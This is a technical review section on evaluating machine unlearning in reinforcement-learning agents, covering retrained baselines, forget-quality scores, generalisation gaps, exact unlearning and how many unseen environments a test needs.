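### The retrained agent still does well

Ye and colleagues used retraining as a baseline in the grid world, aircraft landing, virtual home and maze explorer. In all four tasks, the retrained agent had never trained in the forgotten environment, but it performed nearly the same there as the original agent. They attribute this to generalisation. In the grid world, for example, the agent had learned from the other layouts to avoid obstacles and reach the target quickly.

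This result makes it possible to split the loss in the forgotten environment into two parts. Let O, R and U be the returns there of the original, retrained and unlearned agents. Then

$$O - U = (O - R) + (R - U).$$

O − R measures what training in that particular environment added, and R − U measures how far unlearning pushed the agent below one that had never trained there. In the grid world, O − R was close to zero, so R − U accounts for nearly all of the fall from −44 to −273.5. The decremental method therefore removed little that the agent could have learned only in Environment 1. It mostly suppressed skill that the agent could also learn from the other nineteen layouts and needs in unseen ones.

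An agent made to fail in an environment behaves quite differently from one never trained in it, and an outsider may be able to detect the difference. Someone who tests the unlearned agent in all twenty layouts will find that it does well in most of them and badly in Environment 1, which suggests that the owner of Environment 1 asked for deletion. The same test on an agent retrained without Environment 1 would not point to that owner.

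The finding depends on the environments having a lot in common. If the forgotten maze were the only one with locked doors, the retrained agent would probably do badly there too, and the two definitions of forgetting would largely agree. O − R is therefore worth reporting, because it measures how much there was to forget.

Ye and colleagues built a second baseline, Non-transfer LFS ("learning from scratch"). It retrains on the stored experience from all twenty environments but reverses the sign of the loss for samples from the forgotten one. The resulting agent did considerably worse in the forgotten environment and stayed effective in the others. It is not a retrained agent in the sense used here, because it was trained on the forgotten environment, deliberately to fail there. Reversing the loss is also a strange way to lower the return, because it trains the network to make its Q-values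 in that environment as wrong as possible, whether too high or too low.

### Choosing a reference by purpose

If someone withdraws consent to the use of their data, the natural comparison is an agent retrained without that data, because the request covers what the agent learned from that person and not what it could have learned from everyone else. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark for language models around this purpose and deliberately left out "behavior level" unlearning, which aims to stop a model's unwanted behaviour.

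Retraining is a weaker reference when the goal is to remove a harmful behaviour, because leaving out one environment removes the behaviour only if no other environment teaches it. If a delivery robot learned to cut across the flower beds in one training garden, and two other gardens reward the same shortcut, a robot retrained without the first garden would still take it. Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction for classifiers. When the goal is privacy, the model should show no sign of exposure to the data, but when the goal is to remove bias, it should stop predicting the biased labels.

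The performance definition comes closer to this second purpose, but low return is a poor measure of whether a habit has gone. A robot that stands still and one that gets lost among the flower beds both earn little, but the lost one may still trample flowers. Counting the behaviour itself, in both training and unseen gardens, is a better measure.

The comparison changes again when the data is poisoned, which Gong and colleagues include among their reasons for unlearning. An attacker edits training trajectories so that the agent performs badly, and the owner removes the influence of those trajectories to restore its performance. Unlearning then succeeds if it raises the agent's return, and the target is the return of an agent retrained on the clean trajectories.

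The best argument for making the agent fail deliberately remains that a building's owner may want to keep its floor plan secret from anyone watching the robot. Even then, the owner should want the robot to fail only in that building, so the retrained agent is still the right reference for unseen environments.

### The forget-quality score

Ye and colleagues also report a "forget quality" score, which they adapted from TOFU. In that benchmark, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented biographies of 200 authors, with 20 questions about each. The task was then to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio divides the average length-adjusted probability of several wrong answers by that of a paraphrased correct answer. A higher ratio means that the model assigns less probability to the correct answer relative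 to the wrong ones.

The score compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distribution curves:

$$D = \sup_x |F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)|.$$

Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference. For models trained with and without 20 of the authors, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning methods in the benchmark reached 0.05, even when forgetting only two authors. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still defines the score by comparison with a model retrained only on the retained data.

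In the version for agents, actions take the place of answers. Let c(s) be the probability that the agent takes the correct action in state s, the one that brings it closer to the target, and let w(s) be the average probability of the wrong actions. Over N steps in the forgotten environment, the cumulative truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{w(s_1) + \dots + w(s_N)}{c(s_1) + \dots + c(s_N)}.$$ An agent that gives the correct action a probability of 0.94 and each of three wrong ones 0.02 has a ratio of about 0.02. A random agent has a ratio of 1. Ye and colleagues compute the ratio over the first step, the first two steps and so on, normalise the values, and compare the resulting curve with that of a "retained agent".

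The paper does not specify which agent is the reference, and it uses "retained models" for both of its baselines. The choice changes the meaning of the score. If the reference is the ordinary retrained agent, which does well in the forgotten environment, a high score means that the unlearned agent does well there too, which would be a failure to forget under the paper's own definition. If the reference is the Non-transfer agent, the score fits that definition, but it measures whether two ways of making an agent fail produce similar failures, rather than whether the unlearned agent resembles one that has never seen the environment.

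The results suggest that the reference was the Non-transfer agent. Both unlearning methods raised forget quality above its level before unlearning. If the reference had been the ordinary retrained agent, the original agent should already have scored well, because the two performed almost equally in the forgotten environment. This is only an inference, and it conflicts with the paper's statement that an effectively unlearned agent should have a high truth ratio, "resembling an agent that has never seen" the environment. An agent that has never seen the environment has a low ratio if it generalises as well as the paper's baseline did.

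The statistics are also doubtful. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent values, but the ratio over the first twenty steps includes all nineteen steps used in the previous ratio. Even with independent values, the test has little power on a short trajectory. With 20 values per agent, two curves can be 0.4 apart and still give a p-value of 0.08. If normalising means dividing each agent's values by their own total, two agents get the same curve even when one's ratios are all ten times higher than the other's.

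Mazes add another problem because they often have more than one good route. In the bottom left corner of the small grid, going up and going right both lead to the target in four moves. If the evaluator counts only up as correct, an agent that goes right with a probability of 0.97 and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other moves has a ratio of 33 in that cell, even though its route is just as short.

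The adaptation also dropped TOFU's tests on real authors and general facts about the world, which matter more for generalisation because neither appears in the fine-tuning data. Maini and colleagues combine these tests with tests on the retained authors to measure "model utility", which they report alongside forget quality. They take the harmonic mean of nine scores so that one very low score lowers the result sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48. Ye and colleagues define utility as the average return in the retained environments. In the grid world it stayed between 25.075 and 25.175 throughout unlearning, but it does not measure performance in unseen environments. A harmonic mean would not work for returns, which can be negative, so it is simpler to report each group of environments separately.

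### Changes in return and in the generalisation gap

Let J(e) be an agent's average return in environment e. For a group g of environments, the change in return is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{e\in g}\big(J_{\text{after}}(e) - J_{\text{before}}(e)\big),$$

with "before" referring to the original agent and "after" to the unlearned one. An evaluation should report this change for the forgotten environment, the retained environments and the unseen environments. Repeating the calculation with the retrained agent or the extra-training control in place of the unlearned agent shows how much of each change has another explanation.

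The generalisation gap G is the average return in the retained environments minus the average return in the unseen ones. Its change is

$$\Delta G = \Delta_{\text{retained}} - \Delta_{\text{unseen}}.$$

The agent may perform better in the retained environments than in the unseen ones only because the unseen layouts are harder. Subtracting this performance gap before unlearning from the gap afterwards removes any fixed difference in difficulty. A positive result means that the agent's performance fell more in the unseen environments than in the retained ones.

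If the gap between the agent's performance in retained and unseen environments widens after unlearning, that is a sign that unlearning protected only the environments it was meant to retain. An agent that still avoids obstacles by following an intact general rule should do about as well in a new layout as in an old one. But the decremental loss protects only a sample of retained states, so the network's outputs can stay the same for those states while changing in unseen layouts.

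The near-copy experiment in *Data Duplication*, described in the previous section, allows a rough calculation. The table gives average rewards for the agents trained with deep Q-learning.

| Agent | Remaining environments | New test environment | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.91 | 48.35 | 5.56 | |
| Retrained | 52.45 | 44.13 | 8.32 | +2.76 |
| Decremental | 53.66 | 43.16 | 10.50 | +4.94 |
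| Poisoning | 53.51 | 45.32 | 8.19 | +2.63 |

The decremental method nearly doubled the gap, as we would expect if it protected only the listed environments. But the gap also widened by 2.76 points after retraining, which protects no environments, so only the other 2.2 points count against the decremental method. Rewards in identical environments differed by up to 1.2 points in the same experiment, so those extra 2.2 points are suggestive at best. Poisoning widened the gap slightly less than retraining did.

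The gap can also mislead when reported alone. If an agent gets worse by the same amount everywhere, the gap doesn't change, just as if the agent had suffered no damage. The gap also widens if extra practice improves performance in the retained environments but leaves it unchanged in the unseen ones, even though the agent has lost nothing. And if the unseen layouts need longer routes, the same proportional damage causes a larger absolute loss there. For example, taking 10% more steps adds 2 steps to a 20-step route but 4 to a 40-step route. Reporting both changes in return alongside the gap, for both the unlearned agent and the control, deals with the first two problems. Choosing unseen layouts that were about as hard for the original agent as the retained ones helps with the third.

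### Exact unlearning

The unlearned agent should be compared with the whole distribution of agents that retraining could produce, rather than with a single retrained agent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora set this standard for exact unlearning, with a neutral stand-in taking the deleted user's place. It requires every measurable outcome, such as "the agent walks into the obstacle in cell 5", to have the same probability after unlearning as after retraining. An agent that meets this standard would therefore match retraining in unseen environments as well, and over-unlearning relative to retraining would be impossible.

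Nguyen-Tang and Arora's method relies on a learner that never depends much on a single user. They call a learner ρ-TV-stable if changing one user moves the distribution of its output by at most ρ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. To achieve this, the learner bases its decisions on noisy totals of visits, transitions and rewards.

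It stores the totals in a binary tree, where each node covers a block of episodes and has its own Gaussian noise. The total after seven episodes, for example, combines a block of four, a block of two and a single episode. Deleting a user then works as follows:

1. The algorithm replaces the user's record with that of the stand-in and works up the tree through the blocks that contain it.
2. At each block, it checks by a random test whether the old noisy total can also serve as a draw from the new distribution. If so, it keeps that total and moves up.
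3. If the test fails, it computes a new noisy total and retrains from the next episode that depends on it.

If every block passes, the learned policies stay as they are. With T episodes, the probability of any retraining is at most about $\rho\sqrt{2\log_2 T}$. For a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, this bound is about 6%. The expected computation is of the order of $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ times that of full retraining.

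The price is slower learning. Regret is the total return that the learner misses compared with the best policy. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT} + H^3S^2A + \frac{H^{2.5}S^2A}{\rho}.$$

A smaller ρ makes retraining rarer but increases the last term, because it requires more noise. In the example above with ten steps per episode, the noise in each block has a standard deviation of about 1,700 visits. Some increase is unavoidable, since Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that every ρ-TV-stable learner has regret of at least the order of $H\sqrt{SAT} + HSA/\rho$.

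The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and it is an open problem how to extend the guarantee from tables to large state spaces, where the learner has to use function approximation. No such proof exists for a neural-network agent trained on twenty mazes, so the evaluator has to compare it with a sample of retrained agents.

### An audit with many retrained policies

Li and colleagues carried out such a comparison in detail for imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded human actions and receives no rewards. The policies also perform one task in one setting, so the audit does not test generalisation to unseen environments. Its use of retrained policies as a reference also applies to reinforcement learning.

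The data consists of 130 demonstrations in which a person guides a robot arm to move a cup to a target. Thirty of them teach the arm to release the cup at the wrong point, so that it topples. The task is to forget these 30 and keep the other 100. For the main experiments, the researchers used ACT, a type of policy that plans 50 actions at a time and carries out the first 25. They compared three ways of changing the original policy:

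- Redirection trains it towards good actions in the states where the bad demonstrations branch off from the good ones.
- Gradient ascent increases its error on the 30 bad demonstrations.
- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the 100 good ones and serves as the equal-training control.

One of the audit's two questions is whether the edited policy acts like a retrained one. Li and colleagues measured how much the edited policy's actions differ from a retrained policy's in the same states. Retrained policies also differ from each other, so the researchers trained three independently and used the average difference between pairs as a floor. An edited policy at this floor is as close to a retrained policy as retrained policies are, on average, to one another.

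A membership attack tests whether an outsider can still tell that the policy trained on the bad demonstrations. It estimates this from the policy's error, which tends to be lower on demonstrations the policy has seen. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training demonstration as more familiar than a randomly chosen one from outside the training set. Perfect detection gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Retrained policies, which never saw the 30 demonstrations, averaged 0.639. They scored above 0.5 by chance, because the sample had only 10 outside demonstrations. The unlearned agent's AUC should therefore be compared with the value measured on retrained policies instead of the theoretical 0.5.

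| Policy | Successful trials | Difference from retrained, branch states | Attack score | Error on the 30, relative to retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20 of 20 | 1.81 (floor) | 0.639 | 1 |
| Original | 5 of 20 | 3.99 | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Redirected | 18 of 20 | 3.45 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned | 9 of 20 | 3.92 | 1.000 | 0.19 |

The redirected policy almost always placed the cup correctly, but the attack still detected the bad demonstrations perfectly, and the policy's actions had moved only a quarter of the way from the original policy to the floor. An evaluator who measured only task success would have concluded that the policy had forgotten the demonstrations. The results differ because redirection edits a short stretch of each demonstration, about 8.6% of the frames. In that stretch, the policy's error rose to the level of a retrained policy's. In the final part of each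 demonstration, the error stayed at a fifth of that level, so the policy retained most of what it had learned.

Gradient ascent failed in the opposite way. After 300 steps, the error on the bad demonstrations was 1.59 times the retrained level, and the difference in actions had grown to 8.01. The attack score was 0.557, no higher than for retrained policies, which suggests successful forgetting, but this score depends only on how the demonstrations rank, and raising all the errors together doesn't change the ranking. On the robot, the ascent policy succeeded in only 7 of 20 trials. This resembles an agent that does worse in the forgotten maze than one that has never seen it.

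To combine the measures in one test, Li and colleagues trained 19 retrained policies that differed only in their random seeds. They described each policy by three numbers: its difference in actions, its relative error on the bad demonstrations, and its attack score. The atypicality of a policy is its largest deviation from the retrained group on any of the three, in units of the group's own spread. Each retrained policy gets a value too, by comparison with the other 18. If K is the number of retrained policies, then

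$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of retrained policies at least as atypical}}{K+1}.$$

The test needed 19 retrained policies because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/20, or 0.05. With five it would have been 1/6. Every edited policy was more atypical than all 19, so each got a p-value of 0.05. The atypicality values were between 16 and 57 for the edited policies and at most 3.3 for the retrained ones. The test can show that an edited policy differs from retrained ones, but a high p-value would not prove that it had forgotten, because the three numbers may not capture every difference.

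The researchers tested the policies on the robot one after another instead of in mixed order, so a gradual change in the equipment could have affected the results. Twenty trials are also too few to show that 18 successes are equivalent to 20. Neither problem affects the attack scores, which require no robot.

The same approach would suit reinforcement unlearning. Retraining nineteen agents for the grid world of Ye and colleagues would take about an hour, at 199 seconds each. These agents would also help to interpret the finding in the first section that the unlearned agent repeated between 70% and 95% of its original state–action pairs in the retained environments. An overlap of 75% would be alarming if two retrained agents shared 98% of their pairs, but little cause for concern if they shared only 80% because many mazes have several short routes.

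Each group of environments should have its own floor. In the robot study, the floor was four times higher in some parts of the movement than in others, and a single pooled floor would have made the redirected policy look as good as a retrained one. Retrained agents may agree closely in the mazes they trained in but much less in unseen ones. A pooled floor would then exaggerate the damage in the unseen mazes.

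One original agent is not enough either. Li and colleagues repeated gradient ascent with the same data and settings on three independently trained originals, and the error on the bad demonstrations ended at 1.83, 0.91 and 1.19 times the retrained level. The method overshot badly on the first agent and fell slightly short on the second. An evaluation with only one original agent could have produced any of these results.

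## How many environments to hold out

To test generalisation after unlearning, Ye and colleagues ran agents in five unseen grid-world layouts, after training in twenty others. They compared four methods: decremental unlearning, poisoning, retraining without the forgotten environment, and the Non-transfer baseline, which retrains with a reversed loss for that environment. They averaged each resulting agent's results over the five unseen layouts.

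Ye and colleagues held out five environments to give a 4:1 ratio of training to unseen environments, "analogous to the typical setting" in conventional machine learning. They report that performance held up in the unseen environments, and conclude that their methods erase "only the features specific to each unlearning environment" and preserve the underlying rules the agent learned in training. However, the text gives no values for this test and the chart shows only averages, so readers cannot see how an agent did in any single environment.

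The test does not support a conclusion this strong. An average return or step count can show at most that the agent still performs well, and establishing which rules it follows requires a separate test. Even the claim about performance depends on how well results from five layouts generalise to all the others.

### What five environments can show

Five layouts are enough to reveal broad damage, because an agent that had lost its general rules altogether would need hundreds or thousands of steps in every layout.

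Damage that affects only some layouts is much easier to miss. In the main grid-world experiment, the decremental method noticeably harmed performance in two of the nineteen retained environments (18 and 19). If it harms unseen layouts at the same rate, the probability that none of five random layouts is affected is (17/19)⁵, or 57%. With fifty layouts, it is 0.4%.

Averaging can also hide an affected layout when the held-out set includes one. In Environments 18 and 19, the agent's steps rose from about 19.5 to 26.7. One such layout among five would add only 1.4 steps to the average, less than the 1.6-step rise in the retained environments. If all four methods ran in the same five layouts, the fact that they all did well adds little evidence, because a lucky choice of layouts would improve all four results.

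The evaluator can also set a pass mark and count failures. Suppose the agent would fail in a share p of all possible layouts. It then passes in n random ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For five layouts, the bound is 45%, so an agent that fails in almost half of all layouts still has a one in twenty chance of passing in all five.

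| Unseen environments, all passed | Upper bound on the failing share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With about twenty or more environments and no failures, the bound is close to 3/n. A single failure raises it to 66% with five environments and 9% with fifty. The original agent may fail in some environments too, so an evaluator measuring the damage from unlearning should count only those in which the original agent passes.

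### Where the 4:1 ratio comes from

In supervised learning, a researcher usually starts with a fixed collection of labelled examples. The model cannot learn from examples kept for the test, so the researcher has to balance the needs of training and testing. An 80/20 split is a rule of thumb for doing this.

The rule works well for large collections because 20% of a large number is still a large number. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly. If the researcher has 10,000 photographs and tests on 2,000, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

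$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 2000} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. With 25 photographs, the same split leaves five for the test, and the standard error is 13 points. A researcher with a million photographs could also test on 2,000, a ratio of 499:1, and the result would be as precise as in the first case. Precision depends on the number of test examples and hardly at all on the ratio.

The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Ye and colleagues write that the two fields differ here, because the samples in a supervised training set are independent while an agent's experience samples depend on one another in time. Test runs in the same environment are also dependent. If the only way to the target is through a narrow gap, an agent that cannot find the gap will do badly in every run, so a hundred runs in that maze are not a hundred independent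 examples of how well it handles mazes. Each environment therefore counts as one independent example, and the published test has five.

Keeping to a 4:1 ratio of training to test layouts would also needlessly tie the size of the test to the size of the training set. To test on 50 unseen layouts, the owner would have to train the agent in 200.

### More environments or more runs

Given a fixed number of test runs, the evaluator can spread them over many environments or concentrate them in a few. Suppose the original and the unlearned agent start each run from the same position in the same unseen layout, and the evaluator records the change in return. The change differs from run to run within a layout, and its average differs from layout to layout. With n environments and m runs in each, the squared standard error of the overall average is

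$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}.$$

Here $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation between environments and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between runs in the same environment. Extra runs in the same environments reduce only the second term. The table shows three ways to use 500 runs if $\sigma_E$ is 10 points and $\sigma_R$ is 20.

| Environments | Runs in each | Squared standard error | Standard error |
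|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 + 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 + 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 | 1.0 |

With only five environments, the standard error would stay at about 4.5 points however many runs the evaluator added. The 95% confidence interval is roughly ±12.7 points for five environments and ±3.4 for fifty. The interval for five is especially wide because the evaluator also has to estimate the spread between environments from only five values. If unlearning lowered the agent's performance by ten points on average, the evaluator would detect a statistically significant loss only about four times in ten with five environments, but almost every time with fifty.

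By this formula, 500 environments with one run each is the best of the three designs. However, a single bad run doesn't show whether the agent was unlucky or always struggles in that environment. Several runs per environment can show which environments the agent fails in, so 50 environments with 10 runs each is a reasonable compromise.

The standard deviations of 10 and 20 are illustrative, and in the grid world the damage may vary more between environments. Under the decremental method, the return fell by about 66 points in each of Environments 18 and 19. Even if it had not changed in the other seventeen retained environments, the standard deviation between environments would have been about 20. With that value and the same 500 runs, the standard error is 9.0 for five environments and 3.0 for fifty.

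Running both agents in the same layouts prevents differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. The original agent took about six more steps in Environment 17 than in Environments 18 and 19, so an evaluator who used a different set of layouts for each agent could easily mistake the effect of a harder set for damage from unlearning.

### Generating environments instead of rationing them

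A program that places obstacles at random can produce as many layouts as the evaluator wants. Ye and colleagues already had such a program, but checked its layouts by hand for enclosed cells. A short search outwards from the target can automate this check, because any free cell it never reaches is enclosed. The original agent takes about 20 steps to reach the target, so one run in each of 500 new layouts would take only about 10,000 steps.

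Generalisation researchers have used generators in this way for years. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. Each level has its own layout, determined by a number called a seed, so it counts as a separate environment. There are about 4.3 billion seeds. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to Procgen, a set of sixteen games. It recommends training on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in its easy version, and testing on the generator's full range of levels.

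This is still common practice. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the first 200 levels of each Procgen game for training and an unlimited number of later ones for testing. *Leveraging weights signals* (Moulin, Elbers and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest contrast with the 20-and-5 test. It also trained each CoinRun agent in 20 environments, but tested it in 500 unseen ones, a ratio of 1:25.

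A small generator can run out of new layouts. Five obstacles fit into a five-by-five grid in 53,130 ways, while twenty obstacles fit into a ten-by-ten grid in more than 10²⁰ ways. Moulin and colleagues trained each agent in one environment from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and tested it in 1,000. Because the task allows relatively few layouts, they added random noise to the observations so that none would exactly match those seen in training. The underlying layout could still be one from training, however. Discarding test layouts that also appear in the training set ensures that the layouts themselves are new.

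The choice of test levels can affect a conclusion even when there are far more than five. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared two network designs on Heist, a Procgen game in which the player has to find keys and open locks in a maze. Each evaluation consisted of 128 runs on levels drawn at random from a set of 100 held-out levels. Three evaluations of the same trained agents gave p-values from 0.028 to 0.27 for the difference in return on the held-out levels, so a single evaluation could have given either a significant or a non-significant result. The difference in the generalisation gap was significant in all three.

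Keshari recommends fixing the random seed for every draw, so that all agents face the same levels, and choosing the statistical tests before the analysis. This is particularly important when a generator produces the levels, because an evaluator who doesn't like a result can generate another fifty and repeat the test.

Some owners cannot generate new environments automatically. A company that trains a robot in 25 real buildings, for example, could divide them into five groups of five and train five agents, leaving out a different group each time. Every building then serves as an unseen environment once, which gives 25 results instead of five. The company has to run both training and unlearning five times, and results from buildings in the same group are not fully independent because they come from the same agent. A recommendation service usually has enough customers to hold out hundreds of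 them.

### How many training environments an agent needs

Testing on more unseen environments lets the evaluator measure generalisation more precisely, but how well the agent generalises depends partly on how many environments it trained on. Early experiments with generated levels showed that, to generalise, agents need far more training levels than researchers had been using.

In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so only the number of levels differed. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and averaged each result over 10,000 runs. They also ran a similar experiment, with three repeats, in random mazes of three to 25 cells a side, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine area around it. The table gives the percentage of levels that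 agents with the larger type of network solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

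The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new levels. The gap almost disappeared with 16,000 training levels. In the mazes, it took about 64,000 levels to reduce the gap to one percentage point. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved only 87.6% of new ones.

The Procgen study found the same pattern across more games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps and with four repeats. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly, learning details of those levels that did not help in others. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point even improved performance on the training levels. The researchers suggest that the easier levels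 in a large set help the agent learn skills it can use on the harder ones.

In another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, agents saw about as many environments as in the grid-world test. The agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, moving on only after solving the current level, and they rarely got beyond the twentieth. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when they were tested on levels in random order, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

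Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) extended the finding from games to language models in *RLVE*. They built 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one kind, such as Sudoku puzzles or sorting tasks, and checks the answers. An environment here is broader than one maze layout, since it can supply an unlimited number of problems. They set aside 50 environments at random, took 50 problems from each, and trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger collection contained all the smaller ones.

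All four models did better on the held-out environments as the number of training environments grew. Because a single environment provides unlimited problems, the improvement must come from variety, not the amount of data. The design also shows how little the ratio of training to held-out environments matters. Zeng and colleagues let it go from 1:50 to about 5:1 but used the same 2,500 test problems throughout, which made the results comparable. A constant 4:1 ratio would have required a different test for each set of training environments.

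*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar trend for language models that use tools such as databases and web search. The average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and progress slowed after that. The tests come from existing benchmarks, so the scores measure transfer to other tasks, not performance on new environments from the same generator.

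By these standards, twenty training environments is very few. If an agent generalises poorly before unlearning, its performance in unseen environments might hold up only because it was already poor. This probably does not explain Ye and colleagues' result, because their retrained agent did well in a layout it had never seen. Their agent receives ten relevant features instead of a picture, which may make it easier to generalise from a few layouts.

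In some tasks, the agent may well fail to generalise even before unlearning. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of Heist and compared them with a random policy. After 25 million steps, the agents scored 6.94 on the training levels, against 3.54 for the random policy. On held-out levels, they scored 3.00 and the random policy 3.15. If the held-out score were still 3.00 after unlearning, that would not be evidence that a general rule had survived. The evaluator should therefore run the random policy on the unseen environments too, and confirm that the original agent clearly beats it there.

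The agents also need to choose their actions in the same way before and after unlearning. Some policies give each action a probability, and the evaluator can either sample from these or always take the most probable action. In Miner, another Procgen game, the agents Keshari trained scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while the random policy scored 1.17. Switching rules between the two tests could therefore look like severe damage or a large recovery. Of the eleven published codebases in which Keshari found tests on held-out levels, nine sampled actions without an explicit choice at evaluation.

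### Repeating the training

Testing one agent in hundreds of environments gives a precise estimate of how well that agent generalises, but another agent trained with the same method may generalise better or worse.

In the CoinRun results, the share of new levels solved by agents with the larger network and 1,000 training levels had a standard deviation of 2.24 points across the five repeats. Each result was an average over 10,000 test runs, so chance in the choice of test levels accounts for only about 0.4 points. Nearly all the variation came from training, including the choice of training levels, so more test runs would not have reduced it.

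If the evaluator tests k independently trained agents in the same n environments, with m runs in each, the squared standard error becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{knm},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation between agents. This leaves out a further source of variation, which is that different agents may fail in different layouts.

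Suppose $\sigma_S$ is 5 points and the other two are still 10 and 20. Testing one agent in fifty environments, with ten runs per environment, gives a standard error of 5.3 rather than 1.7, because the $\sigma_S$ term adds 25 to the squared standard error. Testing ten agents in the same fifty environments, with one run per agent in each, also takes 500 runs but reduces the standard error to 2.3. In the grid world, training ten agents and applying unlearning to each would take less than 40 minutes, based on the times Ye and colleagues report.

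Whether these repeats are necessary depends on the question. An owner who wants to know if one particular robot is still safe to use can test that robot, and the variation between agents is irrelevant. Researchers who claim that a method preserves generalisation need to apply it to several original agents. Running the same unlearned agent again does not count as a repeat, and Keshari never treats such re-evaluations as independent tests.

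A handful of repeats may be too few to show whether an agent generalises. In BigFish, a Procgen game in which a fish grows by eating smaller ones, all six agents that Keshari trained beat the random policy on held-out levels, averaging 2.82 against 0.84. But their scores varied so much that the result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing eight games.

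## Which environments to hold out

An environment generator can produce hundreds of unseen environments, but the evaluator still has to decide how they should differ from the training environments. An unseen maze could have the same number of obstacles in new places, be twice the size, or have locked doors. An agent may cope with some of these changes and fail with others. After unlearning, the evaluator must also decide how closely the unseen environments should resemble the forgotten one.

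### Three meanings of "unseen"

Some generators accept only a seed, so a researcher can choose how many seeds to train on but not what the resulting levels have in common. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this makes it hard to test one feature at a time, such as the number of obstacles. They recommend generators that let the researcher set the important features directly and fill in the rest at random. Ye and colleagues had some control of this kind. In separate experiments on the strength of unlearning, they varied grid size from 5×5 to 15×15 and the number of obstacles from 10 to 20.

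With this control, an evaluator can run three tests. Suppose an agent has trained in two types of ten-by-ten grid. Sparse grids have 10 obstacles and a target at least ten moves away, and crowded grids have 20 obstacles and a nearer target.

- **New layouts from the same generator** (interpolation): a sparse grid with a distant target and the obstacles in new places.
- **New combinations of familiar features** (combinatorial interpolation): a crowded grid with a distant target.
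- **Values outside the training range** (extrapolation): a grid with 30 obstacles, or one of 15×15 cells.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is fixed at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction is fixed at 1. Setting both to 0.5 is a new combination. They also define new combinations as points inside the convex hull of the training set, which here is a triangle, but their example lies outside it. It is safer to use the simpler criterion that the agent has trained with each value but never with both together.

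Extrapolation is probably the hardest test, especially when it involves a new kind of thing, such as the agent's first locked door, rather than more of something familiar. An ordinary agent can't be expected to handle entirely new values correctly. If the original agent already fails outside the training range, its failure there after unlearning is not evidence of damage. New layouts from the same generator are more useful for detecting damage because the original agent is most likely to succeed in them. New combinations test the same rules more strictly, since the agent has to go round many obstacles and still make progress towards a distant target.

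The number of properties set outside the training range matters too. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a training method for simulated robots using versions of each task in which two physical properties, such as mass and friction, were between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. They then tested the robots with values up to 4.5 times normal. In most tasks, returns stayed high when one property exceeded 3 times its normal value but dropped significantly when both did.

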